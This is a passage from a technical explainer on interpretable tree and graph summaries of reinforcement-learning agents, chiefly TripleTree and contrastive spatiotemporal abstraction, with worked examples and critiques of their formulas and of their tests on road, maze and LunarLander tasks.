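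This order puts detail where the agent spends its time. It suits someone who wants good predictions on average, but an engineer looking for rare failures may find that a small, mixed leaf near a wall is never split. The rule also ranks leaves by how mixed they are, not by how much a split would help. If the agent's actions in some large region are close to random, the procedure can keep splitting that region with very little benefit. Like CART, it never revises a split, and Bewley lists more scalable and more nearly optimal tree-learning algorithms among the future work in his thesis.

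### An earlier mixture of action and value

Bewley and Lawry know of only one earlier tree whose impurity measure combines action and value. Saghezchi and Asadpour (2010), in *Multivariate Decision Tree Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, grew oblique trees for an agent that was still learning, so that the agent could treat all the states in a leaf as one. They tested these trees on the mountain car and puddle world tasks, and reported higher rewards, fewer steps to finish and smaller trees.

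An earlier method shows how a learner's needs differ from an observer's. *Reduction of Learning Time for Robots Using Automatic State Abstraction*, by Asadpour, Nili Ahmadabadi and Siegwart, scores a split by how much it would improve the agent's choices. For each action, the method takes the change in the probability of choosing it on each side of the split, multiplies that by the action's value there and by that side's share of the records, and adds the two products. The split's score is the highest of these sums.

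Suppose the agent chooses an action half the time in some region. A split divides the region into equal halves. The agent chooses the action 90% of the time in one half, where it is worth 10, and 10% of the time in the other, where it is worth 2. Multiplying each half's share of the region by the change in the action's probability and by its value gives a sum of 0.5 × 0.4 × 10 − 0.5 × 0.4 × 2, or 1.6. If the agent still chose the action half the time on both sides, the sum would be 0, however much the values differed.

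If an agent prefers braking equally strongly at 2.75 and 2.85, this method gains nothing from a split between them. That is sensible for a learner, because the distinction doesn't affect its choices. But an observer who wants to know which cars will crash needs that split. TripleTree can make it because it adds the value gain to the action gain instead of multiplying value by a change in action.

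Liu and colleagues (2018) had already fitted a tree to an agent's value function and tracked transitions between its leaves, and Jiang, Hwang and Lin (2019) had grown a tree on state changes. Bewley and Lawry cite both but know of no earlier work that represents policy, value and movement in a single tree.

### From leaves to a graph

When the tree is complete, TripleTree goes back through the log in order and replaces each record with the leaf it falls in. A short episode might then read A A A B B A C. The next step is to divide this sequence into stays, where a stay is an unbroken run of records in the same leaf:

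| Stay | Length in steps | Where the agent goes next |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | B |
| B | 2 | A |
| A | 1 | C |
| C | 1 | End of episode |

The probability of moving from one leaf to another is the share of stays in the starting leaf that end with that move. The agent stays in A twice, then goes once to B and once to C, so each move has a probability of 1/2. B leads to A with a probability of 1, and C leads to the end of the episode, which has its own marker in the graph. TripleTree also stores the average length of the stays before each kind of move. The agent spends 3 steps in A before it goes to B and 1 step before it goes to C.

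Counting records instead of stays would give a different result. Four records fall in A, and the next new leaf is B for three of them and C for one, so the probabilities would be 75% for B and 25% for C. They differ only because one visit lasted longer. Bewley and Lawry count stays to avoid this double counting, and keep the durations as a separate number.

The result is a leaf-transition graph, with a point for each leaf and an arrow for each observed move between leaves. TripleTree calculates the graph after building the tree, so it doesn't affect where the tree splits. The paper uses it mainly to simulate likely paths through the state space. The transition probabilities can rest on few observations. With 10,000 records and 200 leaves, the average leaf has 50 records. If a typical stay in a leaf lasted five steps, those records would cover only 10 stays, divided among all the possible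 destinations.

### Predictions on four roads

A tree that uses the same leaves to predict actions, value and movement may predict each one less accurately. Bewley and Lawry measured this effect on four versions of the road, which differ only in their rewards. The last column gives the range of values on their charts of the fitted trees.

| Reward at left wall | Reward at right wall | Reward per unit of speed | Range of predicted value |
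|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 to 3.6 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 to 3.5 |
| 10 | 10 | −1 | 4 to 10 |
| −100 | −100 | 1 | −100 to 0 |

The agents were not neural networks. The road is simple enough for dynamic programming, which works out the best policy from the known rules of a task, here on a grid of 30 positions by 30 speeds. For each version, Bewley and Lawry recorded 10,000 observations in episodes of 100 steps from random starting states. They then grew trees of up to 200 leaves with different weights, and tracked three losses as the trees grew:

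- for actions, the share of wrong predictions;
- for value, the root-mean-square error, which is the square root of the average squared error;
- for state changes, the root-mean-square error for each feature divided by the standard deviation of that feature's changes, added over the features.

As expected, a tree grown for one purpose alone always had the lowest loss for that purpose. A shared tree that weighted all three purposes equally ended with almost the same loss for actions and state changes as the specialised trees, but it needed more leaves to get there, and the gap was widest at around 50 to 100 leaves. Sharing increased the loss more for value, especially on the road with penalties of 100.

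The two braking cars show why value is harder. A car moving at speed v needs about v²/0.002 of road to stop, or 0.8 at a speed of 0.04. Above a speed of about 0.077, the whole road is too short. The boundary between cars that can stop in time and cars that can't is therefore another curve that the tree has to approximate with a staircase of small boxes. The value drops by up to 100 across this boundary, so a box that straddles it mixes values near 0 with values near −90. The actions and state changes are much the same on both sides, so adding leaves there does little to improve those two measures.

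Trees grown only on state changes predicted actions very well because the action in the road task is an acceleration, so the change in speed from one step to the next is the action itself. Such trees would probably predict actions less well in a task where the effect of an action depends on many other things.

A single tree describes the agent's actions, value and movement over the same regions. Three specialised trees would predict better on every measure, but each state would then belong to three regions with different boundaries, and a reader would have to work out how they overlap to see what the agent does, how it fares and where it goes. In the road environment, using a shared tree makes predictions slightly worse for actions and movement and noticeably worse for value.

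### Why value gets the largest weight

Bewley and Lawry say that the best weights depend on what the tree is for. For a tree with many purposes, they suggest minimising whichever of the three losses is worst. They compare the losses, which have different units, by dividing each by the loss of a single-leaf tree, which predicts the average of the whole log everywhere. For example, if the single-leaf tree gets 40% of actions wrong and a larger tree gets 4% wrong, the larger tree's ratio for actions is 0.1. If its ratio for value is 0.3, value is the worse of the two and should get more weight.

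They repeated this for 21 sets of weights, spaced evenly over all possible proportions, and for trees of several sizes. Value had the worst ratio for most weights. The main exception was when state changes had no weight and were predicted worst. The worst ratio tended to be lower when all three measures had some weight and when value had more of it. Bewley and Lawry used charts of these results to choose θ = [0.2, 0.6, 0.2] as close to the best compromise for this road.

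This choice is reasonable for the task, but it was judged from charts of one very small environment. Under these ratios, the same proportional improvement also counts as equally useful in all three predictions. An engineer who mostly wants to know when the agent will brake could accept a poor value estimate and choose quite different weights.

### Value estimates from short episodes

Some of the difficulty with value may come from the log. Each value estimate sums the rewards until the end of the episode, but the road episodes stop after 100 steps even if the car is still moving, so the estimates leave out rewards the agent would have collected later.

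If an agent earns the same reward at every step and γ is 0.99, the full value is 100 times that reward. The return recorded at the start of a 100-step episode is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, of the full value. With ten steps left, it is less than 10%, and the average over the episode is about 37%. For a car that averages a speed of 0.02 and earns a reward of 1 per unit of speed, the true value is about 2, but the estimates for the same state would be 1.27 at the start and 0.19 with ten steps left.

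The number of steps left is not one of the state's features, so no split can separate these estimates directly. They add variation within leaves that a larger tree cannot remove. On the road with penalties of 100, an error of 1 or 2 is small compared with the penalty for a crash. A car that is going to crash also hits the wall early in its episode, so the log contains the crash. On the roads where values lie between 0 and 3.6, the same error could be a large part of the total if cars often keep going until the time limit.

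Truncation could be more serious for an agent whose failures take a long time to develop. If a crash comes 20 steps after the recording stops, the states recorded before it still get a good value. An observer can drop the last part of each unfinished episode, but that loses data, and with a γ of 0.99 the part to drop would be long.

Another remedy is to estimate the missing rewards. Asadpour and colleagues describe a tree-growing method, Continuous U-Tree, in which a record's value is its immediate reward plus γ times the current estimate for the leaf the agent enters next. This value doesn't depend on how much of the episode is left. But Continuous U-Tree assumes the agent will choose the best action from then on. To describe an existing agent, one would have to use the value of what the agent actually does, and any errors in the leaves' estimates would then carry over into the records'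 values.

### Scale effects in the state changes

The formula for state changes has a separate problem. Variance is in squared units, so putting features on the same scale requires dividing it by the squared standard deviation. Bewley and Lawry divide by the standard deviation itself, and some of the difference in scale remains. Suppose that on the road the change in position has a standard deviation of 0.05 per step and the change in speed has one of 0.001:

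| Contribution to impurity | Position | Speed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0.0025 | 0.000001 | 2,500 to 1 |
| Variance ÷ standard deviation | 0.05 | 0.001 | 50 to 1 |
| Variance ÷ squared standard deviation | 1 | 1 | 1 to 1 |

With the published formula, position accounts for 98% of the state-change impurity before the first split. Dividing later by the impurity of the whole log cannot correct this, because it rescales the total without changing each feature's share. The shares also depend on the units. Recording position in centimetres instead of metres multiplies its contribution by 100.

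The damage probably shrinks as the tree grows. The change in position is the car's speed, so splits on speed quickly reduce that part of the impurity. If the speeds are evenly spread, dividing them into seven equal bands reduces the variance within each band to 1/49 of the original, and the two features then count about equally. This would explain how trees grown on state changes alone still predicted the accelerations so well. The damage is likely to matter most in trees with few leaves, which are also the easiest to read.

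The description beside the formula also specifies the reciprocal of the standard deviation, so the missing square is unlikely to be a printing error. The paper does have at least one printing error, in its formula for Gini impurity. For six accelerations and four brakings, the printed formula gives −0.42, but the correct value is 0.48. Bewley and Lawry have released a Python version of TripleTree, which must calculate Gini impurity differently if it works, and anyone who uses it should also check how it scales the state changes. The loss they report for state changes is scaled correctly, because it divides a root-mean-square error by the standard deviation, which has the same units.

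### Fitting the lander

For a harder test, Bewley and Lawry used the continuous version of LunarLander. The agent was a deep network trained with Soft Actor-Critic, a reinforcement-learning method, and was the highest-scoring policy for the task in a public collection of trained agents. They adapted the action impurity to handle two throttles and weighted all three measures equally, without repeating the search for good weights they had done in the road environment.

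They grew a tree of up to 1,000 leaves on 100,000 observations. To avoid fitting chance patterns, they used losses on a separate validation set to choose a tree with 450 leaves. Each leaf covers about 222 observations on average.

None of the three losses came close to zero, and Bewley and Lawry say state changes were the hardest to predict. They argue that the tree still captures enough of the system's statistical properties to be useful. Their charts and simulated paths show, for example, that the agent lands differently from the left and from the right. This is a fair defence of the tree as a description of broad tendencies, but weaker support for its prediction in any single state. They also did not test whether the tree could fly the lander. Every CART tree in the 2023 preprint on oblique trees failed that test, even at a depth that allows 1,024 leaves.

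The lander's movements could be hard to average for several reasons. Its velocity and rotation depend on throttle settings that can vary within a leaf, and Bewley and Lawry suspect that rapid changes in the side engine explain some leaves where the rate of rotation jumps. The two leg contacts are also hard to average because they stay the same for most of the flight and then change from 0 to 1 in a single step. If a leg touches down in 5 of a leaf's 222 observations, the leaf's predicted change is about 0.02, which is wrong for all 222.

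## How much of the environment does the tree capture?

Each leaf of TripleTree stores one average change in state for all its records, whatever actions the agent took in them. The average therefore depends on both how the environment responds to each action and how often the agent chooses it. On the road, accelerating adds 0.001 to the car's velocity, and braking a car that is moving right subtracts 0.001. If the agent accelerates in 70% of a leaf's records and brakes in the rest, the average change is 0.0004, although neither action changes the velocity by that amount. An agent that accelerated in 30% of the records would produce an average of −0.0004 on the same road.

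The environment's own dynamics are the probabilities T(s′|s, a) of reaching each next state s′ after taking action a in state s. The closed-loop dynamics describe how states change when this agent is choosing the actions:

P(s′|s) = Σₐ π(a|s) T(s′|s, a)

where π(a|s) is the probability that the agent chooses action a in state s. Bewley and Lawry describe a tree grown only on state changes as a model of the environment's dynamics, but it is more exactly a model of the agent and environment together. That is what an engineer needs to predict where the car will go while the same agent keeps driving. It can mislead an engineer who wants to know what would happen under a different driver.

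### An agent that always brakes

If the agent always brakes when a car moving right is past position 2.5, then π(accelerate|s) is 0 in those states. The formula therefore multiplies T(s′|s, accelerate) by zero, and the log contains no information about what accelerating there would do. If a second road differed only in having a safety device that cuts the engine whenever a driver accelerates within 0.5 of a wall, the agent would produce the same log on both roads, however long it drove. No method could distinguish the two roads using only that log.

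An observer can try to fill the gap from nearby states. If the agent accelerates at 2.4 and brakes at 2.6, the observer might assume that accelerating has the same effect at both positions. This assumption is true on Bewley and Lawry's road but false on the road with the safety device, and the observer can't tell from the log which road it came from.

Sorting a leaf's records by action removes only part of the agent's influence, because the agent also affects which states within the leaf appear in the log. For example, a leaf might cover positions from 2.4 to 2.8 and speeds up to 0.06. A cautious agent might mostly enter it at a speed of 0.01, brake, and stop within a distance of 0.05. A reckless agent might enter at 0.05, brake, and crash because it needs a distance of 1.25 to stop. The share of braking cars that crash would differ greatly between the two logs, even though the road and the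 action are the same.

### Data that would fill the gap

To learn what accelerating near the wall does, an observer needs records of cars that accelerated there. One option is to make the agent occasionally choose at random. If it has two actions and chooses randomly in 10% of steps, about half of those choices will match what it would have done anyway, so about 5% of records will show the alternative. With 10,000 records and 200 leaves, that is two or three per leaf on average. Some of the random choices will cause crashes. Because they are isolated single steps, the observer also learns little from them about what happens when a car keeps accelerating.

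Variation that is already in a log can be misleading. Suppose a human driver accelerates toward the wall only when a gate in it is open, and the log doesn't record the gate. The log would make accelerating toward the wall look harmless. Choosing actions at random avoids this problem because the choices don't depend on the gate.

Intervening directly is more efficient when a simulator allows it. An engineer can place the car at position 2.7 with a speed of 0.02, make it accelerate, and record the result. One trial is enough for that state because the road is deterministic, but an environment with random effects needs repeated trials. This method requires control of the environment, whereas the observer in Bewley and Lawry's black-box setting only watches.

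### Trees that store the effect of each action

A tree can represent the environment's dynamics if it keeps a separate prediction for each action. *Stochastic Dynamic Programming with Factored Representations* (Boutilier, Dearden and Goldszmidt, 2000) does this for Markov decision processes whose states consist of separate features. For each action, a dynamic Bayesian network specifies which current features affect each feature at the next step. Decision trees store the network's probabilities, and another tree stores the rewards.

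As a small example, suppose a car is either fast or slow and the road is either icy or dry. The probabilities that the car will be fast at the next step might be:

| Now | After braking | After accelerating |
|---|---|---|
| Slow, dry | 0 | 0.9 |
| Slow, icy | 0 | 0.4 |
| Fast, dry | 0.1 | 1 |
| Fast, icy | 0.8 | 1 |

The tree for braking tests speed first, and tests for ice only if the car is fast. The tree for accelerating tests for ice only if the car is slow. Each tree therefore needs three leaves instead of four.

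The reduction is much larger with more features. Ten yes-or-no features give 1,024 possible states, so a table of transitions for one action has 1,024 × 1,024 entries, or over a million. If a three-leaf tree is enough for each feature, 30 probabilities describe the same action. This simple version assumes that the features' next values are independent of one another, given the current state and action.

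The trees also speed up planning. Boutilier and colleagues adapted dynamic programming to work directly on trees that represent policies and values, so it generally needs one calculation per leaf rather than one per state. *SPUDD*, by Hoey, St-Aubin and colleagues, instead uses algebraic decision diagrams, whose branches can rejoin, so a part shared by several branches needs to be stored only once.

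An engineer with such a model can look up what accelerating near a wall would do, even if no agent has tried it, but only because whoever supplied the model specified the result. SPUDD, for example, assumes that the environment has already been described with decision diagrams. Someone with only the log of an agent that always brakes would have to guess the numbers in the "accelerate" tree.

### Linear model U-trees

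*Toward Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Linear Model U-Trees* (Liu, Schulte and colleagues, 2018) came closer to learning such a model from an existing agent. It extended Continuous U-Tree, a tree-growing method from Uther and Veloso (1998), by giving each leaf a linear formula instead of a constant. Each action has its own tree, and the formulas in its leaves estimate the action's value from the state's features.

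Each training record holds a state, an action, the reward, the next state, and the agent's estimate of the action's value. The method finds the record's leaf and adjusts the formula there toward the agent's estimate. If adjusting the formula no longer helps enough, the method looks for a split that reduces the variance of the action values. Each leaf can optionally count where each action led. If an action has led from one leaf to a second in 7 of 9 cases and then does so again, the estimated probability rises from 7/9 to 8/10.

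Because these counts are separate for each action, they describe the environment rather than the closed loop, apart from the agent's influence on which states appear in each leaf. But an action has counts only if the agent or the experimenter tried it. In what Liu and colleagues call active play, every action is random at first, and the share of random actions gradually falls to zero. Early records therefore contain varied actions, while later ones cover the states that a skilled player reaches but include few alternative actions there. A car that moves at random in Mountain Car rarely gets far up either hill, so the counts for unusual actions near the top would probably be sparse.

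In 2018, Liu and colleagues tested the method on three games, with a deep Q-network as the agent. The table gives the average reward per episode when each model played the game itself. Linear model U-trees learned from active play, while CART trees learned from a record of the network's training.

| Game | Network | Linear model U-tree | CART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | −126 | −150 | −157 |
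| Cart Pole | 176 | 148 | 101 |
| Flappy Bird | 123 | 103 | 79 |

The comparison with CART isn't quite even, because the training data differed. When Liu and colleagues trained their own trees on the record of the network's training, the trees scored slightly lower in every game but still beat CART. They point out that this record includes many poor states the network visited before it had learned to play. Such varied data is useful for learning what each action does, but it can make it harder for a tree to copy a skilled player.

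Liu and colleagues measured how closely the trees matched the network's action values and how well the trees played. None of these results tests the transition counts, so they don't show how well the trees predict what an action does.

Readable models of an environment's transitions appear to be much rarer than readable copies of a policy. Saulières surveys more than 250 papers published up to 2024. Apart from methods based on objects and their relations, the survey lists four that make the transition function interpretable. Only one of them, by Degris and colleagues (2006), uses a decision tree to represent it. The survey also lists 16 methods, including TripleTree, that build a readable substitute for an existing environment, and finds that all 16 change only how states are represented.

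### Abstract policy graphs

Another group of methods summarises the closed loop as a graph, as TripleTree does with its leaves. Topin and Veloso (2019), in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, introduced abstract policy graphs, in which each point is a group of states and each arrow gives the probability of moving to another group after one action. Their method needs the agent's policy, its value estimates and a set of recorded transitions. It works as follows:

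1. Discard every transition in which the current policy would have chosen a different action.
2. Put the remaining states into one group per action.
3. Find the group and yes-or-no feature with the greatest effect on value, and split that group by that feature.
4. Repeat step 3 until no feature has an effect above a set limit.
5. Count how often transitions from each group lead to each other group.

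The size of a feature's effect in step 3 is the absolute value of

(v₀ − v₁) × √(p₀p₁)

where v₀ and v₁ are the average values of states without and with the feature, and p₀ and p₁ are their shares of the group. Suppose a group holds 100 braking states. The 20 near a wall have an average value of −50, and the other 80 have an average of −5. The effect of being near a wall is 45 × √(0.2 × 0.8), or 18. If ice divides the same group in half, with averages of −18 and −10, its effect is only 4, so the method splits on the wall. The square of this measure equals the reduction in variance that CART would calculate. Within one action group, the method therefore picks the same feature as a CART tree grown on value.

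Step 1 makes the summary faithful to the current policy, but it discards the records that show what other actions do. Topin and Veloso make this choice deliberately, because they want to explain the transitions under one policy, not to build a new decision process. In their test environment, PrereqWorld, an agent has to make a particular item, which may require other items first. In one small version, the goal is item 1, and items 1 and 2 both require items 3 and 4. A good agent never makes item 2, so its graph contains nothing about how to make it.

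The tree can show the recipes that the agent does use. In another version, one group contains every state in which the agent has items 2 and 3, and in those states it makes item 1. The recipe for item 1 requires those two items, so a person who knows the rules can check that the agent has learned them.

Topin and Veloso assume that the next group depends only on the current one. To test this, they used the graphs to predict the agent's actions several steps ahead in versions of PrereqWorld with 32,768 states. When making an item always had the same effect, the predictions were consistently correct. When chance determined which ingredients the agent used up, accuracy fell gradually with the number of steps. This is encouraging, but PrereqWorld is an artificial task with only yes-or-no features. To apply the method to a car, someone would first have to convert its position and speed into such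 features.

### CAPS

*CAPS* (McCalmon, Le and colleagues, 2022) presents a graph method that also handles continuous features and agents that choose partly at random. It groups no more than 500 time steps of the agent's behaviour using CLTree, a clustering algorithm that scatters artificial points evenly through the space and trains a decision tree to separate them from the real ones. The regions where real points are dense become the groups. The data include the agent's action and value estimate, since states with similar features may still call for different behaviour.

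Moving up the tree merges groups and moving down divides them, so a user can choose a smaller or larger graph. CAPS can also choose the level by minimising the sum of three quantities: an error in the groups' values, the average disorder of the actions within each group, and a penalty for the number of groups. The value error compares a group's average value with the discounted average value of the groups that follow it, but the published formula leaves out the immediate reward. In Mountain Car, where every step has a reward of -1, even a perfect grouping would therefore have an error of 1 in each group. This may not affect the choice of level much when all the rewards are equal, but it could when they vary.

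CAPS labels the arrows in its graph with actions and their probabilities. If the agent sometimes accelerates and sometimes brakes in the same group, a reader can see where each action tends to lead. The graph therefore contains some information about the environment, but only for actions the agent takes. The data is also thin, since 500 steps divided among ten groups and three actions give an average of about 17 records per combination.

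In Mountain Car, the graph shows the agent switching between actions at the bottom of the valley and gaining speed. Once the car is high on the left slope, the agent mostly stops accelerating and lets it roll down and up the other side to the goal. McCalmon and colleagues tested their graphs on about 2,000 simulated steps by counting how often the graph gave the action the agent actually took. CAPS roughly matched or beat two earlier graph methods in four of five tasks. This test doesn't check the arrows, which could still give the wrong probabilities for where the agent goes next.

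### Crossing a region in both directions

Grouping states can make the arrows misleading even when every count is correct. Suppose a tree divides the road by position alone into five regions, A to E. Half of the recorded cars drive from A to E, the other half drive from E to A, and none turn back. Cars leave region B for A as often as for C, so the leaf-transition graph gives both moves a probability of 1/2. A reader would wrongly conclude that a car arriving in B from A has an even chance of turning back.

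The error grows over longer journeys. The graph also gives even chances in C and D, so a car that has just entered B from A appears to have only a 25% chance of reaching E before returning to A. In the log, every such car reached E.

The full state doesn't have this problem, because speed shows which way each car is moving. The loss comes from treating all the cars in a region as interchangeable, which can also produce routes that no car took. For example, if cars entering a crossroads from the west always continue east and cars from the north always continue south, the graph has an arrow in from the west and an arrow out to the south, which together form a turn that no car made.

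This affects the paths that Bewley and Lawry simulate. They search the graph for the most probable chain of leaves between two places, then fit a path through those leaves. Such a path may never have occurred in the log, and their claim that it is still realistic for the agent holds only if the agent's next move depends little on how it entered each leaf. A failed search shows only that the log contains no chain of moves between the two places, though they treat it as useful evidence that the agent can't get from one to the other.

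### Movements that cancel out

Averaging state changes also loses information about direction. If ten cars cross a region to the right at a speed of 0.03 and ten cross to the left at the same speed, the average change in position is 0. On a chart of average movement, this region looks the same as one full of parked cars. With 15 cars going right and five going left, the average is 0.015, which looks like a slow drift to the right.

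The two cases differ in the standard deviation of the changes, which is 0.03 for the ten cars in each direction and 0 for parked cars. Bewley and Lawry therefore chart the impurity of the state changes in each leaf to show which averages deserve the most confidence. The length of stays is another check. If the region is 0.6 wide, each moving car leaves after about 20 steps, while a parked car never leaves.

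### Finer regions or a longer memory

Splitting each region at a speed of 0 would fix both problems on this road, because cars moving left and right would no longer share a leaf. TripleTree favours this split when state changes have enough weight, because it greatly reduces the variance of the change in position. A tree grown only on actions might never make the split if the agent behaves the same way in both directions. In *Summarising and Comparing Agent Dynamics with Contrastive Spatiotemporal Abstraction*, Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2022) choose splits directly from transition probabilities, though they do so to compare an agent's behaviour at different times.

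Finer splits leave fewer records in each region. An estimate of 50% has a standard error of about 16 percentage points when it is based on ten stays, and about 22 when it is based on five. Splitting by direction is still worthwhile here, because it replaces mixed probabilities of 1/2 with 0 and 1, which a few stays can estimate well. A split that doesn't separate different movements only makes the estimates noisier. As Bewley and colleagues point out, a single region is a useless model, while a separate region for every state is no easier to understand than the original system.

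Another remedy is to remember the previous region. The graph would then hold one set of probabilities for cars that entered B from A and another for cars that entered from C. This works even when the log doesn't record speed, in which case no split could separate the two directions. Storing a separate average movement for each entry side would also stop opposite movements from cancelling out. But the number of possible transition probabilities rises quickly:

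| | 10 regions | 200 regions |
|---|---|---|
| Current region only | 90 | 39,800 |
| Every region split in two | 380 | 159,600 |
| Current and previous region | 810 | 7,920,200 |

Most of these transitions would never occur, since an agent usually moves between neighbouring regions. But a log of 10,000 records would still be too small to estimate many of the remaining transitions reliably, and few people would want to read the resulting graph. Remembering only the previous region may also not be enough. If two cars enter B from A at different speeds and only one can stop before the far side, their previous region does not distinguish them.

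It is easier to check a particular doubtful path against the log. An engineer who wonders whether cars from A turn back in B can count how often the sequence A, B, A occurs. The same check would be useful for the lander. In Bewley and Lawry's simulated paths, approaches from the right sometimes miss the landing zone, but those paths join leaves that may come from different flights, so a recorded episode with a miss would be stronger evidence.

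## How can trees show what changed as an agent learned?

An agent's policy changes as it learns. The environment responds to each action as before, but the agent chooses different actions, so the closed-loop dynamics change from one episode to the next. A leaf-transition graph built from the whole training log would average the agent's early, unskilled behavior with its later, expert behavior.

An engineer could compare separate trees grown at each stage of training, but CART is unstable, so a boundary could move even if the agent's behaviour didn't change. The arrows between regions are also hard to compare when the regions differ from tree to tree.

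Contrastive spatiotemporal abstraction uses one set of regions for the whole training history. It places their boundaries where transition patterns differ most between stages, then groups the episodes into periods of similar behaviour. Each period gets its own graph over the same regions. The method uses only the episode number, state and next state from each record, not actions or rewards. Bewley and colleagues presented it at a 2022 workshop on explainable AI.

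### Measuring how much stages differ

For each stage i, let Jᵢ be the share of its recorded steps that go from each region to each other region, including steps that stay in the same region. The entropy of these shares measures how unpredictable a step is:

H(J) = −Σ J log₂ J

The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares the entropy of all the stages pooled together with the average entropy of the separate stages:

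JSD = H(Σ ρᵢJᵢ) − Σ ρᵢH(Jᵢ)

where ρᵢ is the weight of stage i and the weights add up to 1. The result is the amount of information that one step gives, on average, about the stage it came from. If every stage has the same pattern of steps, the divergence is 0.

As a simplified example that considers only visits, suppose one agent spends 80% of its time on the left of the road and 20% on the right, while another does the reverse. With equal weights, the pooled visits are half left and half right, so their entropy is 1 bit. Each agent's own visits have an entropy of about 0.72 bits, so the divergence is about 0.28 bits. If the agents never visited the same side, the divergence would be 1 bit.

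Comparing transitions can reveal differences that don't show up when comparing visits. If an agent changes sides at every step in one stage and never changes sides in another, it may still spend half its time on each side in both stages. The divergence between the visits is then 0, but the divergence between the transitions is 1 bit.

### Growing the regions and periods

The algorithm starts with one region that covers every state. Like CART, it tries each feature and candidate threshold, but it scores each split by the resulting increase in divergence, minus a fixed penalty α. It makes the best split and repeats until no split raises the divergence by more than α. Without the penalty, it would keep splitting, because splitting a region never lowers the divergence.

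Bewley and colleagues set α to 0.05. A split down the middle of the road would easily pass this test for the two agents above, since it raises the divergence from 0 to 0.28. If the agents had spent 55% and 45% of their time on the left, the divergence would rise by only 0.007, and the algorithm would not split the road.

The algorithm then fixes the regions and puts all the episodes into one period. It tries every allowed place to cut the period in two, and a second penalty, β, applies to each extra period. The gain from a cut is the period's weight multiplied by the divergence between its two parts. If a period holds 20% of the total weight and its parts differ by 0.1, the gain is 0.02, which exceeds the β of 0.01 that Bewley and colleagues used. If the period holds only 5% of the weight, the same difference gives a gain of 0.005, so the algorithm makes no cut.

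A short lapse therefore has to be drastic to get its own period. Periods also had a minimum length, 25 episodes in one experiment and 15 in the other, so an agent that drove dangerously for ten episodes and then recovered could not get a separate period in either. Bewley and colleagues made the weights proportional to the number of records, so an episode of 200 steps counts four times as much as one of 50. This gives an agent that wanders around more influence than one that goes straight to its goal.

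### The maze

In the first experiment, an agent moves a marker around a square maze, with coordinates x and y from 0 to 10. Two horizontal walls, at y = 3 and y = 7, block part of the way. The agent earns 100 points for reaching a goal area and loses 100 for entering a penalty area. An episode ends when the agent enters either area, or after 200 steps. Bewley and colleagues trained the agent with Soft Actor-Critic for 750 episodes. They updated the policy only between episodes, so that each episode came from a single version of the agent.

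The method reduced this history to 12 regions and 10 periods. Its first split was at y = 3 and its third at y = 7, exactly on the walls, although the algorithm had no map. The agent's ability to get past the walls changed during training, so transitions near them differed greatly between early and late episodes. The candidate thresholds were 0.1 apart, which made an exact match possible, but the algorithm had nearly 200 to choose from.

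This is good evidence that the splits can have an understandable cause. But the maze is an unusually favorable test, because its walls run parallel to the axes, like the sides of the regions.

The algorithm made its first cut in time at episode 397. Several period boundaries line up with jumps or turns in the agent's reward curve, even though the algorithm did not use that curve. The graphs also show where in the maze the agent had trouble, which a reward curve cannot show. In two separate spells, the agent often failed to leave the bottom-left corner. In the sixth period, it often got stuck below the upper wall, which it later learned to pass by making a sharp right turn.

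### The lander's training history

For LunarLander, Bewley and colleagues recorded 250 episodes in which the agent acted at random, then turned on learning for another 250. The random half served as a check, since the policy doesn't change there and a sound method should put no period boundaries in it. The method produced 12 regions and 6 periods, and all five boundaries fell in the learning phase, before the reward settled at about 150. A reward of 200 counts as a solution, so the agent became fairly competent but not expert.

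The graphs suggest how the agent's approach from the left developed. At first the craft moved left while tilting too far. It then drifted left more slowly, avoided the left side for a while, and settled on curved approaches that ended in a landing. Bewley and colleagues wrote the labels for the regions, so this account depends partly on how they interpreted those regions.

Eight of the eleven splits use horizontal position or velocity. Bewley and colleagues attribute this to gravity, which largely determines vertical movement and doesn't change as the agent learns. Variation between episodes could also explain it, because the algorithm chose the regions by comparing 500 individual episodes rather than 6 periods. Random actions and small differences at the start can send one flight to the left and the next to the right under the same policy. If the first spends 80% of its time on the left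 and the second spends 80% on the right, a central split gains 0.28 bits even though the agent has learned nothing in between.

The random half of the log doesn't rule this out, because it tests where the periods begin and end, not why the regions have their shape. Grouping the episodes into blocks of, say, 20 before choosing the regions would average out much of the chance variation. The method already allows such grouping to deal with sparse data, but Bewley and colleagues didn't use it in either experiment.

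### A representative episode for each period

A graph with 12 regions can still be hard to picture, so the method also picks one real episode to represent each period. It gives every episode in the period the score

(1/L) Σ log P(next region | current region)

where L is the number of steps and P is the probability of that step in the period's graph. The episode with the highest score becomes the prototype.

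Suppose one episode has four steps with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, and another has four steps with a probability of 0.6 each. Averaging the logarithms of these probabilities is equivalent to taking their geometric mean, which is about 0.52 for the first episode and 0.6 for the second. The second is more representative because it has no very unlikely step.

The score is biased toward uneventful episodes, because staying in a region is usually much more probable than leaving it. An episode that stays in one region for 100 steps, with a probability of 0.95 at each step, has a geometric mean of 0.95. If two of those steps are instead moves to other regions, with a probability of 0.02 each, the mean falls to about 0.88. In a period when most flights land and a few hover, the prototype could therefore be a hovering flight. An engineer can guard against this by looking at several high-scoring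 episodes.

The same probabilities can show which period a given episode most resembles. Bewley and colleagues followed a crash from early in training and found that one move at step 48 ruled out three of the six periods, because none of their episodes contained that move. This is too strict, since a move missing from a limited log may only be rare. Adding a small count to every possible transition would prevent a single step from ruling out a period.

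### Faults that never changed

Bewley and colleagues base their method on the argument, made by Hesslow, Van Fraassen and Lipton, that people explain an event by contrasting it with an alternative. On this view, a good summary of several stages includes only what distinguishes them. The method is therefore not designed to isolate behaviour that stays the same, even when that behaviour is a fault.

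Suppose an agent brakes too late on 5% of its approaches to the right wall throughout training. If the transitions near the wall are the same in every stage, splitting that region doesn't increase the divergence between stages. The tree may therefore leave the region so large that the crashes are hard to see. A TripleTree grown with enough weight on value would probably separate the cars that are about to crash.

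One remedy is to add records from another agent, such as a careful driver, so that the late braking would appear as a difference. An engineer could do this because the part of the algorithm that chooses regions works for any set of agents. A fault that both drivers share would remain hidden. Bewley and colleagues also suggest starting the tree with regions of interest, such as goals and penalty areas, and adding actions and rewards to the data. Either change could expose a constant fault, but the tree would no longer record only differences.

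### Changed movement without changed choices

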